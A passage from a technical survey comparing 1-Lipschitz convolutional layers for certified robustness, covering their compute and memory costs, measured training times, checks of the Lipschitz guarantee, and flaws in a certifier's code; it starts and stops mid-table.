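| SOC | exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution | yes, up to truncation | only as part of the linear map | nothing in the original code; one larger kernel in Orthogonium |
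| Cholesky (dense only) | triangular factorization | yes | no | matrix |
| AOL | one scaling factor per column or channel | no | no | kernel |
| CPL | division by the estimated spectral norm | no | yes | norm; two convolutions remain |
| SLL | one divisor per hidden unit | no | yes | divisors; two convolutions remain |
| Sandwich | two matrices that share the limit | no | no | both matrices; Fourier transforms remain |
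| Penalty (LiResNet) | loss that discourages large norms | no | yes, from the network design | bound for the whole network |

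## What each layer costs in time and memory

A 1-Lipschitz layer uses time and memory for two operations. The parameter transformation runs once per training step, regardless of batch size, and the input transformation runs for every image. BCOP adds computation to the parameter transformation, so it trains slowly but then runs like an ordinary convolution. SOC in its original form stays slow after training because its extra computation is in the input transformation.

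### Operation and memory counts

Prach and colleagues counted both parts for seven layers. Their unit is the multiply-add, a multiplication followed by an addition to a running total, which makes up most of the work in a convolution. The counts depend on the batch size $b$ (the number of images per training step), the image size $s\times s$, the number of channels $c$, the kernel size $k\times k$ and the number $t$ of iterations in any repeated procedure. Three abbreviations keep the table short:

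- $C=bs^2c^2k^2$, the multiply-adds in an ordinary convolution
- $M=bs^2c$, the number of values in the layer's input
- $P=c^2k^2$, the number of weights in the kernel

The row for BRO comes from Lai and colleagues, who used the same notation. In that row, $\kappa$ is the number of columns in BRO's parameter matrix divided by the number of channels.

| Layer | Work on images | Memory for images | Work on parameters | Memory for parameters |
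|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | $C$ | $M$ | – | $P$ |
| AOL | $C$ | $M$ | $c^3k^4$ | $5P$ |
| BCOP | $C$ | $M$ | $c^3kt+c^3k^3$ | $c^2kt+c^2k^3$ |
| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $2.5M$ | $s^2c^3$ | $1.5s^2c^2$ |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $3M$ | $4s^2c^3t$ | $4s^2c^2t$ |
| BRO | $bs^2c^2$ | $2.5M$ | $\kappa s^2c^3$ | $2s^2c^2$ |
| CPL | $2C$ | $3M$ | $s^2c^2k^2$ | $P+s^2c$ |
| SLL | $2C$ | $3M$ | $c^3k^4$ | $5P$ |
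| SOC | $Ct$ | $Mt$ | $c^2k^2t$ | $P$ |

The work columns cover the forward pass in training. Including the backward pass, which computes the gradients, would change these entries only by a constant factor. The memory columns give the size of the intermediate results kept for the backward pass. All entries show only leading terms, and most omit constant factors.

The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* derives the entries. AOL convolves its kernel with itself to find the overlaps between shifted copies. The result has $(2k-1)^2$ values for each pair of channels, or roughly $4P$ in all, and adding the kernel itself brings the total to $5P$. BCOP orthogonalizes $2k-1$ matrices and then needs on the order of $k^3$ matrix products to assemble the kernel.

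Cayley inverts one matrix per frequency, but it can skip half of the frequencies because the Fourier transform of real numbers is symmetric. BRO uses the same shortcut, but LOT does not, and it performs about four matrix products per frequency in every iteration. CPL's power method amounts to convolving a single image, so it requires only $C/b$ compute. SOC needs an upper bound on its kernel's spectral norm, which it computes with Fantastic Four, a formula that takes little compute.

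The parameter work grows with the cube of the number of channels in most layers, but with the square in CPL and SOC, as in an ordinary convolution. In Cayley, LOT and BRO, it also depends on the image size $s$, because these layers hold a separate matrix for each frequency and a larger image has more frequencies.

### A worked example

For a batch of 256 images, an ordinary convolution with 3 × 3 kernels and 64 channels at 32 × 32 pixels, as in an early layer of a CIFAR network, needs 256 × 32² × 64² × 3² ≈ 9.7 billion multiply-adds. A later layer might have 512 channels at 4 × 4 pixels. The convolution needs the same number of multiply-adds there, because $C$ depends on the product $sc$, which is 2,048 in both cases.

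The cost of the parameter work changes a great deal between the two. Dividing it by $C$ gives

$$\text{AOL: } \frac{ck^2}{bs^2},\qquad \text{Cayley: } \frac{c}{bk^2},\qquad \text{LOT: } \frac{4ct}{bk^2}.$$

The next table applies the same division to every layer, with 20 iterations for BCOP, 10 for LOT and $\kappa=1/8$ for BRO.

| Layer | Work on images, relative to $C$ | Parameter work at 32 × 32 × 64 | Parameter work at 4 × 4 × 512 |
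|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1 | 0.22% | 110% |
| BCOP | 1 | 0.24% | 120% |
| Cayley | about 1/9 | 2.8% | 22% |
| LOT | about 1/9 | 110% | 890% |
| BRO | about 1/9 | 0.35% | 2.8% |
| CPL | 2 | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| SLL | 2 | 0.22% | 110% |
| SOC | 5 | negligible | negligible |

AOL's rescaling takes almost no compute in the early layer but more than the convolution itself in the late one. The late layer has 8 times as many channels and 1/64 as many pixels, which makes the ratio of rescaling compute to convolution compute 512 times higher. Cayley's ratio rises only eightfold, because the smaller image also has fewer frequencies. LOT takes a lot of compute in both layers. In the late layer, it performs 86 billion multiply-adds per training step on a kernel with 2.4 million weights.

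All these percentages fall as the batch grows, because the work on the parameters stays the same while the convolution handles more images. With 1,024 images, the late layer's figures would be 28% for AOL, 5.6% for Cayley and 220% for LOT. The relative overhead of CPL's second convolution and SOC's four additional ones would not fall, because each image needs them.

AOL's share grows with the kernel size as $k^2$, while the shares of Cayley and LOT shrink as $k^2$ increases, because these two are Fourier layers and their amount of computation doesn't depend on kernel size. By these counts, the Fourier layers should suit networks with large kernels.

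### Why LOT's largest network does not fit in 80 GB

Prach and colleagues used a test network with five blocks of five convolutions. After each block, the image's width and height halve and the number of channels doubles. They built the network in four sizes, from XS (about 1.6 million parameters) to L (about 100 million), by setting the initial number of channels to 16, 32, 64 or 128.

At size L, the product $sc$ is 32 × 128 = 4,096 in every block, so $s^2c^2$ is about 16.8 million. With ten iterations, LOT's formula $4s^2c^2t$ gives 671 million stored entries per convolution. Each entry is a complex number that takes eight bytes in single precision, so one convolution needs 5.4 GB. All 25 need about 134 GB, which is more than the GPU's 80 GB.

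A smaller batch does not help, because $b$ does not appear in the formula. Prach and colleagues could fit LOT's L network on the GPU only by cutting the iterations from ten to two, which reduces the sum to 27 GB. LOT's accuracy then fell so far behind that of the other layers that they left the result out. They also list no training time for LOT at size M on Imagenette, which is consistent with the formula. The network there has eight blocks, so the sum comes to 54 GB, and the GPU had 48 GB.

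By the same calculation, the parameter transformation takes about 5 GB in Cayley's L network and less than 2 GB in AOL's. An ordinary L network also stores about 1.3 GB of convolution inputs for a batch of 256 images. CPL and SLL store three times as much, and SOC stores five times as much, or about 6.5 GB. The memory for these inputs shrinks with the batch size, unlike LOT's 134 GB.

### Measured training times

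Prach and colleagues then timed the layers on an A100 GPU, averaging the time for the forward pass, backward pass and weight update over 100 batches. The times below are for one epoch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, calculated from the number of epochs they report fitting into two hours. The last column gives the multiply-adds that the formulas predict for the 25 convolutions of the L network, as a multiple of those for an ordinary network.

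| Layer | XS | S | M | L | Predicted work at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 8.6 s | 9.0 s | 14 s | 37 s | 2.0 |
| AOL | 8.6 s | 9.4 s | 20 s | 87 s | 1.7 |
| SLL | 9.8 s | 10 s | 20 s | 91 s | 2.7 |
| SOC | 19 s | 21 s | 36 s | 94 s | 5.0 |
| BCOP | 57 s | 58 s | 77 s | 300 s | 2.8 |
| Cayley | 20 s | 34 s | 100 s | 420 s | 0.6 |
| LOT | 32 s | 110 s | 650 s | out of memory | 17 |

CPL took only slightly longer than a standard convolution, although it performs two of them. SOC, which performs five, took about three times as long as the standard one. AOL and SLL were close to standard in the small networks but slower in the large ones, as expected from their cubic term. At size L, both took nearly as long as SOC.

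The formulas predict the growth in each layer's time better than the time itself. From M to L the number of channels doubles, which multiplies quadratic work by four and cubic work by eight. Epoch time rose by a factor of 2.6 for SOC and 2.7 for CPL, which both do quadratic work, about 4 for Cayley and BCOP, and about 4.5 for AOL and SLL. LOT's time rose sixfold from S to M, the largest size at which it could be run.

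The last column is a poor guide to how the layers rank in speed, though. Cayley should have been the fastest layer at size L but was the slowest of those that ran. AOL should have been a little faster than CPL but took more than twice as long.

### Why the counts and the clock disagree

A GPU performs many operations at once, and a small network does not use its full capacity, so extra work can add almost no time. CPL's network has 64 times as many multiply-adds at size L as at XS, yet an epoch took only 4.3 times as long. Prach and colleagues found that the training time of standard convolutions grew at most about linearly with width, although the number of multiply-adds grows quadratically. They also point out that activations and weight updates take time in every network, which makes the relative differences between layers smaller.

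A layer's speed also depends on how well its operations suit the hardware. For small kernels, PyTorch uses Winograd's algorithm, which can make a convolution up to 2.5 times faster. Layers that work in Fourier space cannot use it. Cayley also has to invert thousands of complex-valued matrices. Each inversion is a sequence of dependent steps, so it is harder to spread across a GPU than a convolution. This probably explains much of the gap between Cayley's predicted and measured times.

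The missing constant factors account for some of the rest. AOL's formula gives 81 multiplications for every triple of channels with a 3 × 3 kernel. If the software zero-pads the kernel to convolve it with itself, it also multiplies the zeros, which brings the total to 25 × 9 = 225 multiplications.

BCOP's times point to a problem with the code instead. An epoch took 57 seconds at XS and 58 at S, although the matrix products need eight times as many multiplications at S, so something other than multiplication must have taken up most of the time. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, which introduced AOC, suggests that the cause is the original BCOP code, which assembles its kernel in nested loops that issue many small operations one after another.

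### Inference and memory on the A100

After training, Prach and colleagues cached everything that does not depend on the image. They added the caching for Cayley themselves because the original code recomputes its matrices at every inference step. AOL and BCOP then had no overhead compared with a standard convolution, but CPL, SLL and SOC still needed their additional convolutions.

Cayley was about twice as fast as LOT because it uses the real-valued version of the Fourier transform. Cayley only matched CPL's speed, although by the formulas it needs about one eighteenth as many multiplications. The network used 3 × 3 kernels, the size at which Winograd's algorithm helps CPL most.

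The memory measurements recorded the peak GPU memory that the network's data occupied, including what the optimizer needs. For the layers that scale efficiently, training memory roughly doubled from one size to the next, in step with the number of channels, so the stored images accounted for most of it. For BCOP, Cayley and LOT, memory grew faster because the parameter term, which is quadratic in the number of channels, dominated.

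At inference, the software can discard each intermediate result as soon as the next layer has used it, and most layers needed about as much memory as a standard convolution. Cayley and LOT needed more because they store a matrix for each frequency instead of a small kernel. The appendix's formulas give $\tfrac12s^2c^2$ entries for Cayley and $s^2c^2$ for LOT, where the input is $s \times s$ pixels with $c$ channels. At 32 × 32 pixels, Cayley stores 57 times as many entries as a 3 × 3 kernel, and LOT stores 114 times as many. At 4 × 4 pixels, Cayley stores slightly fewer entries than the kernel, so its extra memory comes from the early layers, where the input is larger.

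Image size also changed the relative speeds. On CIFAR at size S, an epoch with BCOP took six times as long as one with AOL, and LOT took twelve times as long as CPL. On Imagenette, with images of 256 × 256 pixels, the two ratios fell to about two and four. The formulas predict this drop for BCOP, which builds the same kernel whatever the image size. But the Imagenette times also include loading the images onto the GPU, which took a large part of every epoch and brought all the ratios closer to one. The Imagenette runs also used a different GPU, an A40, and batches of 64.

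### BRO against SOC and LOT

BRO came out after this comparison. Lai and colleagues timed it against SOC and LOT in a LipConvNet with ten convolutions. LipConvNet is a plain convolutional design common in papers on orthogonal layers. They used batches of 512 and mostly RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The table gives their CIFAR-100 training and inference times in seconds per epoch.

| Layer | 32 initial channels | 48 initial channels | 64 initial channels |
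|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 19.2 / 5.3 | 35.4 / 8.7 | 53.1 / 12.4 |
| LOT | 52.7 / 1.4 | 143.0 / 3.0 | 301.8 / 5.8 |
| BRO | 17.3 / 0.9 | 35.2 / 1.1 | 64.4 / 1.6 |

The paper's caption gives the unit as both seconds and minutes. Seconds must be right, because at 302 minutes per epoch, LOT's 200 epochs would have taken six weeks.

BRO trained three to five times faster than LOT. Compared with SOC, it trained 10% faster in the narrowest network, at the same speed in the middle one and 21% slower in the widest. The formulas predict this pattern, since BRO's parameter work grows with the cube of the number of channels and SOC's with the square. At inference BRO was much faster than SOC, by a factor of almost eight in the widest network.

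On Tiny ImageNet, LOT ran out of memory with 48 and 64 initial channels, while BRO and SOC both fitted. In the widest network, an epoch of training took 355 seconds with BRO and 305 with SOC, and inference took 4.9 seconds with BRO and 32.5 with SOC. SOC was also faster in training and slower at inference on CIFAR-100.

BRO is fast partly because these networks use a small $\kappa$ of one eighth. Lai and colleagues varied $\kappa$ in a different design, the residual BRONet. Raising it from one eighth to one half made each epoch 42% longer with 256 channels and 80% longer with 512, while CRA at 36/255 changed by half a point or less.

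The formulas give BRO slightly more parameter memory than Cayley. Yet when Lai and colleagues tried each in the same residual network, they had to halve the number of convolutional layers to fit the Cayley version into memory, but could keep all of them with BRO.

### What AOC's 10% overhead means

The AOC paper states that its layer slows ImageNet training by 10%. The paper's benchmark uses ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, and 224 × 224 pixel images. The table shows the time per training step in milliseconds, with the ratio to an ordinary convolution's time in brackets.

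| Layer | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 137 | 284 | 550 |
| AOC | 239 (1.75) | 354 (1.25) | 622 (1.13) |
| BCOP | 389 (2.85) | 624 (2.20) | 1,116 (2.03) |
| Cayley | 584 (4.27) | – | – |
| SOC | 664 (4.86) | – | – |

AOC's overhead therefore ranges from 13% to 75%, and is highest with the smallest batch. AOC added 102, 70 and 72 milliseconds per step. The last two figures are almost equal although the batch doubled, as one would expect if the extra work involves only the parameters. The benchmark doubled the batch until memory ran out, which is why Cayley and SOC have only one entry each. With 128 images, training used 4.7 GB with ordinary convolutions, 5.3 GB with AOC, 8.6 GB with BCOP, 12.8 GB with SOC and 19.0 GB with Cayley.

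AOC builds on BCOP's kernels, so it is faster than BCOP largely because of its implementation. The new code replaces the nested loops with a single call to the library's convolution routine. It also combines the small kernels in pairs, and then the results in pairs, so that the number of consecutive steps grows only with the logarithm of the kernel size. Finally, it leaves out one of AOC's two parts wherever the stride and the number of channels allow. Without this shortcut, the overhead at a batch size of 512 was 21%. The paper reports an eightfold reduction in added time overall, which matches the table for the largest batch, where BCOP added 566 milliseconds and AOC added 72. With 128 images, the reduction was only 2.5-fold.

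BCOP's overhead grew with batch size, which parameter work cannot explain. BCOP was also 25 to 48% slower than an ordinary convolution at inference, where Prach and colleagues had found no overhead. The likely reason is that ResNet-34 has several layers with a stride of 2, while the network of Prach and colleagues had no strided convolutions. BCOP can only imitate a stride of 2, which quadruples the multiplications in that layer. AOC handles strides directly, and its inference time stayed within 6% of an ordinary convolution's.

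SOC took 4.9 times as long as an ordinary convolution in training and 8.6 times as long at inference, which fits its use of about six terms of the series in training and 12 at inference. Cayley took 4.9 times as long as an ordinary convolution at inference, but if the benchmark used the original code, the layer spent part of that time recomputing matrices it could have cached.

Two choices limit what the benchmark can show. The ordinary convolutions used circular padding, which wraps around the edges of the image, to isolate the overhead of the constraint. The ratios therefore exclude any extra overhead from the padding. The benchmark also omitted AOL, SLL and CPL on the grounds that their weaker constraints should make them faster than AOC. That is plausible for AOL, but CPL and SLL perform a second convolution on every image, and a larger batch does not reduce that overhead per image as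 it does AOC's.

### Faster versions in the Orthogonium library

AOC is the default convolution in Orthogonium, the software library that Boissin and colleagues describe. They repeat the figure of about 10% and also give an upper limit of 13% on ImageNet with a batch size of 256. In the AOC paper, the figure is 13% for a batch size of 512 and 25% for 256. Either the code has become faster since then or one of the batch sizes is wrong.

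The library's merged kernel for SOC shifts work from the images to the parameters but does not reduce the number of multiplications. Five successive 3 × 3 convolutions cover 11 × 11 pixels, so the merged kernel has 121 weights per pair of channels, compared with 45 for the five small kernels together. Boissin and colleagues also replaced the Fantastic Four bound with AOL's in this layer, after which the series needed only three or four terms instead of six.

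For AOL, the library repeats the rescaling several times to get a tighter bound. This adds computation on the parameters but doesn't change the computation needed for inference. The Sandwich layer based on an AOC kernel was still under development.

Other work on orthogonal layers has found similarly low overheads under favourable conditions. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) reports that its constrained ResNeXt, a residual network with grouped convolutions, took 9.6% longer to train on Tiny ImageNet than the same network without the constraint. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the overhead became almost negligible with large batches. It adds that when several GPUs train one network, a single GPU can handle the parameter computations for all of them.

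Larger batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch. The AOC paper limited the batch size to 1,024 images for its robust CIFAR-10 network because robust networks seemed to gain more from additional training steps than from larger batches. A low overhead per image therefore does not guarantee a better network after the same training time.

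## Which layers were left out, and whether the rest keep their guarantee

A fast layer is useless for certification if its Lipschitz constant is above 1. If a network's true constant is 1.1 but the certificate assumes 1, every certified radius is 10% too large, and the network gets credit for images that it may misclassify after a permitted perturbation. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this error, as the coding fault in SLL showed. Prach and colleagues therefore tested whether trained networks stayed within the limit and left out a layer that exceeded it.

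### Two tests for a trained network

One test uses the variance of a batch. Let $a_1,\dots,a_b$ be a layer's inputs for $b$ images and $\mu$ their mean. The batch variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$V_{\text{in}}=\frac1b\sum_i\|a_i-\mu\|_2^2 .$$

A 1-Lipschitz layer $f$ cannot increase it. The mean of the outputs is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them, so measuring from any other point, such as $f(\mu)$, can only give a larger value. The 1-Lipschitz property then supplies the second step:

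$$V_{\text{out}}\le\frac1b\sum_i\|f(a_i)-f(\mu)\|_2^2\le\frac1b\sum_i\|a_i-\mu\|_2^2=V_{\text{in}} .$$

If the variance grows from one layer to the next, the layer is not 1-Lipschitz, whether because of rounding, a mistake in the theory or a bug. The test takes one forward pass and also works for nonlinear layers. But it can miss a violation, since a layer that doubles its input along one direction and halves it along all the others will usually reduce the variance.

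The other test uses power iteration to estimate a layer's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input. The technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* applies it to every linear layer after training. For a convolution, the transposed map that the method needs is itself a convolution, with the kernel flipped and its channels exchanged, so the full matrix isn't needed. A result above 1 proves a violation, but a result slightly below 1 does not quite rule one out, because the method approaches the spectral norm from below. CPL and SLL are not linear, so power iteration can only check parts of them.

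### Why ECO and Sandwich are missing

Prach and colleagues dropped several older methods, including two because they constrain the network only during training and guarantee nothing afterwards, and another because it handles only dense layers. They also dropped ONI, which introduced the orthogonalization formula that LOT uses, because it has no tight bound for convolutions.

ECO was a more serious candidate. *Constructing Orthogonal Convolutions in an Explicit Manner* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a layer designed to be exactly orthogonal. Like Cayley and LOT, ECO sets up one matrix per frequency, but it then transforms the result back into an ordinary kernel. Yu and colleagues reported faster evaluation than SOC and competitive certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

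The released code for ECO failed both tests in Prach and colleagues' network of size S on CIFAR-10. The batch variance rose between layers, and power iteration found layers whose Lipschitz constant was not 1. The product of the layers' norms, which should never exceed 1, reached about $2^{14}$, or 16,000. Such a product can greatly overstate the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but the growing variance is enough to disprove the guarantee. Prach and colleagues limit this finding to the released code and their own architecture. It does not refute the theory behind ECO, but it means that certified accuracy from this code is not comparable with that of other layers.

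Sandwich instead suffered from vanishing gradients. Prach and colleagues measured the gradient norm at several depths of their smallest network. It was 0.18 at the final linear layer, 0.10 after the last block and 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ at the first convolution, so the early layers received almost no training signal. Each block of five convolutions reduced the norm by a factor of 10 to 15, so each layer passed on about 60% of it.

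They also ran into numerical errors and tried a version without the learned scales $\Psi$. With ReLU as the activation, this loses nothing. Since $\text{ReLU}(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, the scales can move into the bias:

$$\sqrt2A^\top\Psi\,\text{ReLU}(\sqrt2\Psi^{-1}Bx+b)=\sqrt2A^\top\text{ReLU}(\sqrt2Bx+\Psi b).$$

Wang and Manchester obtained good results with the layer in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*. The table shows their certified accuracies, averaged over three runs, next to the SLL scores they used for comparison.

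| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL Small | 41M | 44.9 | 34.7 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 236M | 46.5 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 22.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SLL Small | 167M | 26.6 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
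| Tiny ImageNet | SLL X-Large | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.0 | 16.9 | 12.3 |

At every radius on Tiny ImageNet, Sandwich beat an SLL network with 28 times as many parameters. On CIFAR-100 it was roughly level with the small SLL network. The comparison may understate Sandwich's advantage, because the SLL scores predate the erratum to the SLL paper. But the architectures also differed, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the layer alone.

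Sandwich was not unusually slow either. In a separate CIFAR-100 experiment with networks of 48 million parameters, an epoch took 78 seconds with Sandwich layers, 73 with AOL layers and 55 with orthogonal layers.

Its gradients do not have to vanish either. Wang and Manchester fitted small networks to a square wave, which a network fits best by being as steep as possible at the jumps. With a Lipschitz limit of 1, Sandwich and SLL both reached 99.9% of the permitted slope, AOL 77.2% and orthogonal layers 74.1%. With a limit of 10, Sandwich still reached 94.0%, but SLL fell to 67.9%.

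Depth may explain the conflict. If each layer passes on 60% of the gradient, about 5% is left after six layers but only three millionths after 25. A different initialization might also have helped. The failure is therefore evidence against using Sandwich in a deep plain network without further adjustments, but is weak evidence of how it would rank in other designs.

### Approximations in the layers that stayed

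SOC cuts off an infinite series, and Lai and colleagues cite earlier work warning that this could produce layers that are not 1-Lipschitz. If the kernel's spectral norm is 1, the terms after the first five add up to at most $1/5!+1/6!+\cdots\approx0.01$. With twelve terms, which Prach and colleagues used at inference, the error is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹, smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Certificates computed with five terms would be less reliable, because errors of up to 1% per layer can accumulate.

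LOT is harder to judge. Its Newton steps change the singular values the same way Björck–Bowie steps do, so values that start at or below 1 rise towards 1 and never pass it. Stopping early then leaves a layer that shrinks some directions but is still 1-Lipschitz. Very small singular values grow by a factor of only 1.5 per step, or about 58 over the usual ten steps.

Lai and colleagues found that LOT's matrices can fail to become orthogonal even with more Newton steps. They replaced LOT's identity initialization with Kaiming initialization, a common random one, and measured the condition number of the resulting matrices. This is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and it equals 1 for an orthogonal matrix. It was still well above 1 after 50 steps, and the same happened with parameters taken after a few epochs of training. Rounding is the likely cause, because in exact arithmetic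 50 steps would bring even a singular value of 10⁻⁸ close to 1. Lai and colleagues report that the Newton method can break down on such ill-conditioned matrices even in 64-bit precision.

The experiment proves that LOT can lose orthogonality, but not that it broke its 1-Lipschitz guarantee, because a condition number does not show whether the largest singular value is above 1 or the smallest is below 1. Prach and colleagues initialized LOT close to the identity and report no violation.

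BRO uses no iteration, and cutting off its padded border does not affect the guarantee. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues keep the border and compensate for the larger output with a larger stride. The first layer of their BRONet, and six more on ImageNet, are unconstrained convolutions rather than BRO layers. These convolutions have a penalty on their estimated norms, so the network's certificates also depend on those estimates.

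Many of these networks are also designed to exceed the 1-Lipschitz limit in their last layer. Last-layer normalization, which Wang and Manchester used for their certified results, scales each row of the final weight matrix to length 1, but the matrix can still have a norm above 1, so dividing the margin by √2 no longer gives a valid certified radius. One can instead divide the predicted class's lead over each other class by the distance between the two classes' rows and take the smallest result. Lai and colleagues use a certificate adapted to this layer.

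Prach and colleagues added a constant of 10⁻⁶ to SLL's rescaling to prevent division by numbers close to zero. This is safe if the constant enlarges the number that divides the weights, which it does not do in the original code. Long CPL runs sometimes ended in undefined numbers, so they repeated those runs with different random seeds. Such a crash ruins the accuracy but does not produce a false certificate.

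### Bounding the norm from above

CPL also depends on the power method, and underestimating the norm has a particularly large effect because the formula divides by its square. If the estimate is 1% too low, the most negative factor changes from −1 to $1-2/0.99^2\approx-1.04$, so the layer may stretch a change by 4%. In the worst case, 25 of these layers would have a combined constant of 2.7. The 100 extra iterations that CPL's designers run before evaluation are therefore important.

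Gram iteration avoids the risk by approaching the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $M$ by $M^\top M$, which squares all the singular values and makes the largest one dominate. After $n$ steps, it takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and then its $2^n$-th root:

$$\|M\|_2\le\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},\qquad M_{i+1}=M_i^\top M_i .$$

Gram iteration gives an upper bound at every step because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 has a spectral norm of 1. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method gives 0.951 at first and 0.985 after four steps. Gram iteration starts at 1.345 and reaches 1.001 after four steps. If stopped early, Gram iteration only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, while the power method makes it too large.

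One can also compute the singular values of a convolution exactly. Brau and colleagues note that this usually makes training more computationally intensive, but a certificate requires the calculation only once, after training.

### A formally verified certifier and three flaws in GloRo

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that their certification code is correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that checks a program against a mathematical specification. The code uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and adds a bound on the error wherever it rounds a number.

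In the process, they found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo:

- **Normalization:** In the power method's rescaling step, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, this gave a norm of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.
- **Ties:** The code was meant to exclude the winning class from its list of rivals, but it excluded every class with the same score. If all the scores were equal, it certified the prediction at any radius.
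- **Rounding:** With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was zero, so the code certified every output at any radius.

To show that the normalization flaw mattered, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The GloRo code then computed a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

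An attacker has to construct such a network on purpose. For a layer with a norm near 1, the added constant changes the estimate by only about a billionth. On three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally with GloRo's method, the verified CRA was almost the same as the unverified one.

| Dataset | Radius | Verified CRA | Difference from GloRo's code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
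| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | −0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | −0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | −0.22 | 19 hours |

The verified certifier's Gram iteration slightly overestimates the norms, which may account for part of even these small differences. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, so it does not cover rounding in the forward pass. Rounding is also a question for LipNeXt, which is trained in low precision.

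### Which errors could change a ranking

Published accuracies show how much an error in the Lipschitz constant matters. The widest BRO network that Lai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 in their LipConvNet comparison had a CRA of 36.7% at 36/255 and 25.2% at 72/255, a drop of 11.5 points. At that rate, a Lipschitz constant 1% above the assumed value overstates the CRA at 36/255 by about 0.1 points, and an error of almost 9% overstates it by a full point. In a 25-layer network, an excess of 0.35% per layer could compound to an error of almost 9% if every layer stretched the same perturbation.

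ECO's violations were potentially far larger than this, so leaving it out was justified. Correcting SLL's coding fault put SLL behind AOL at the larger radii. CPL's ranking could change if someone certified it with a poorly converged norm. SOC's truncation at inference is far too small to have any effect, and BRO's padding can only lower its score.

Some layers differ so little that minor errors matter. In the narrowest LipConvNet on CIFAR-100, LOT led BRO by 0.1 points when both used the same loss. An error of 1% could reverse that order, and so could an error of 0.22 points, the difference between verified and unverified CRA on CIFAR-10.

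Adversarial attacks are not sensitive enough to resolve such cases. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on a BRONet for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, accuracy under attack was 76.1% and CRA was 69.9%, so the attack did not contradict the certificates. But given the network's clean accuracy of 81.1%, CRA would have exceeded accuracy under attack only if an error had roughly doubled the certified radii.

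## Certified accuracy under equal training time

Seven layers remained after these exclusions: AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC. Prach and colleagues trained each of them in the same network, with the same loss and optimizer, for the same number of hours. This setup removes most of the differences that make the published scores hard to compare. A layer's speed also affects its score, because a network with slower layers processes fewer images in the time available.

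### One network, one loss and three time budgets

The network is the plain one from the timing experiments, with 25 convolutions in five blocks. It uses MaxMin activations and has no batch normalization or skip connections of its own. After each block, the network discards half of the channels and rearranges every patch of 2 × 2 pixels into extra channels, so each convolution's output is the same size as its input. Prach and colleagues wanted the results to depend less on how each layer type initializes its weights, according to the technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*.

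The networks come in four widths, with about 1.6 million (XS), 6.3 million (S), 25 million (M) and 100 million (L) parameters. BCOP networks have fewer because BCOP builds each 3 × 3 kernel from about a third as many parameters as the kernel has weights.

The loss has an offset of 0.40, twice the margin required for a certificate at 36/255. Prach and colleagues added the factor of two to help the network generalize to new images. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with a learning rate that rises and then falls once during each run. Batches contain 256 images, or 64 for Imagenette.

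Prach and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, separately for each combination of layer, size and dataset. For each combination, they did 16 two-hour runs (12 on Imagenette) with random learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 and random weight decays between about 0.000003 and 0.0003. They held back 10% of the training images and chose the pair of values with the highest CRA at 36/255 on those images. They then trained with this pair for 2, 10 and 24 hours.

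Each run lasted a fixed number of epochs, calculated from the measured time per epoch to fit the training budget. The table gives the number of epochs that fit into two hours at size M.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 522 | 148 | 108 |
| AOL | 367 | 123 | 108 |
| SLL | 353 | 118 | 110 |
| SOC | 201 | 63 | 68 |
| BCOP | 94 | 39 | 51 |
| Cayley | 70 | 30 | 47 |
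| LOT | 11 | 5 | – |

On CIFAR, the CPL network could update its weights about 102,000 times in two hours and the LOT network about 2,100 times. In 24 hours, CPL completed roughly 6,300 epochs and LOT 130.

### The ranking after 24 hours

The next table shows the best CRA at 36/255 that each layer reached at any size, with the size in brackets.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
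|---|---|---|---|---|
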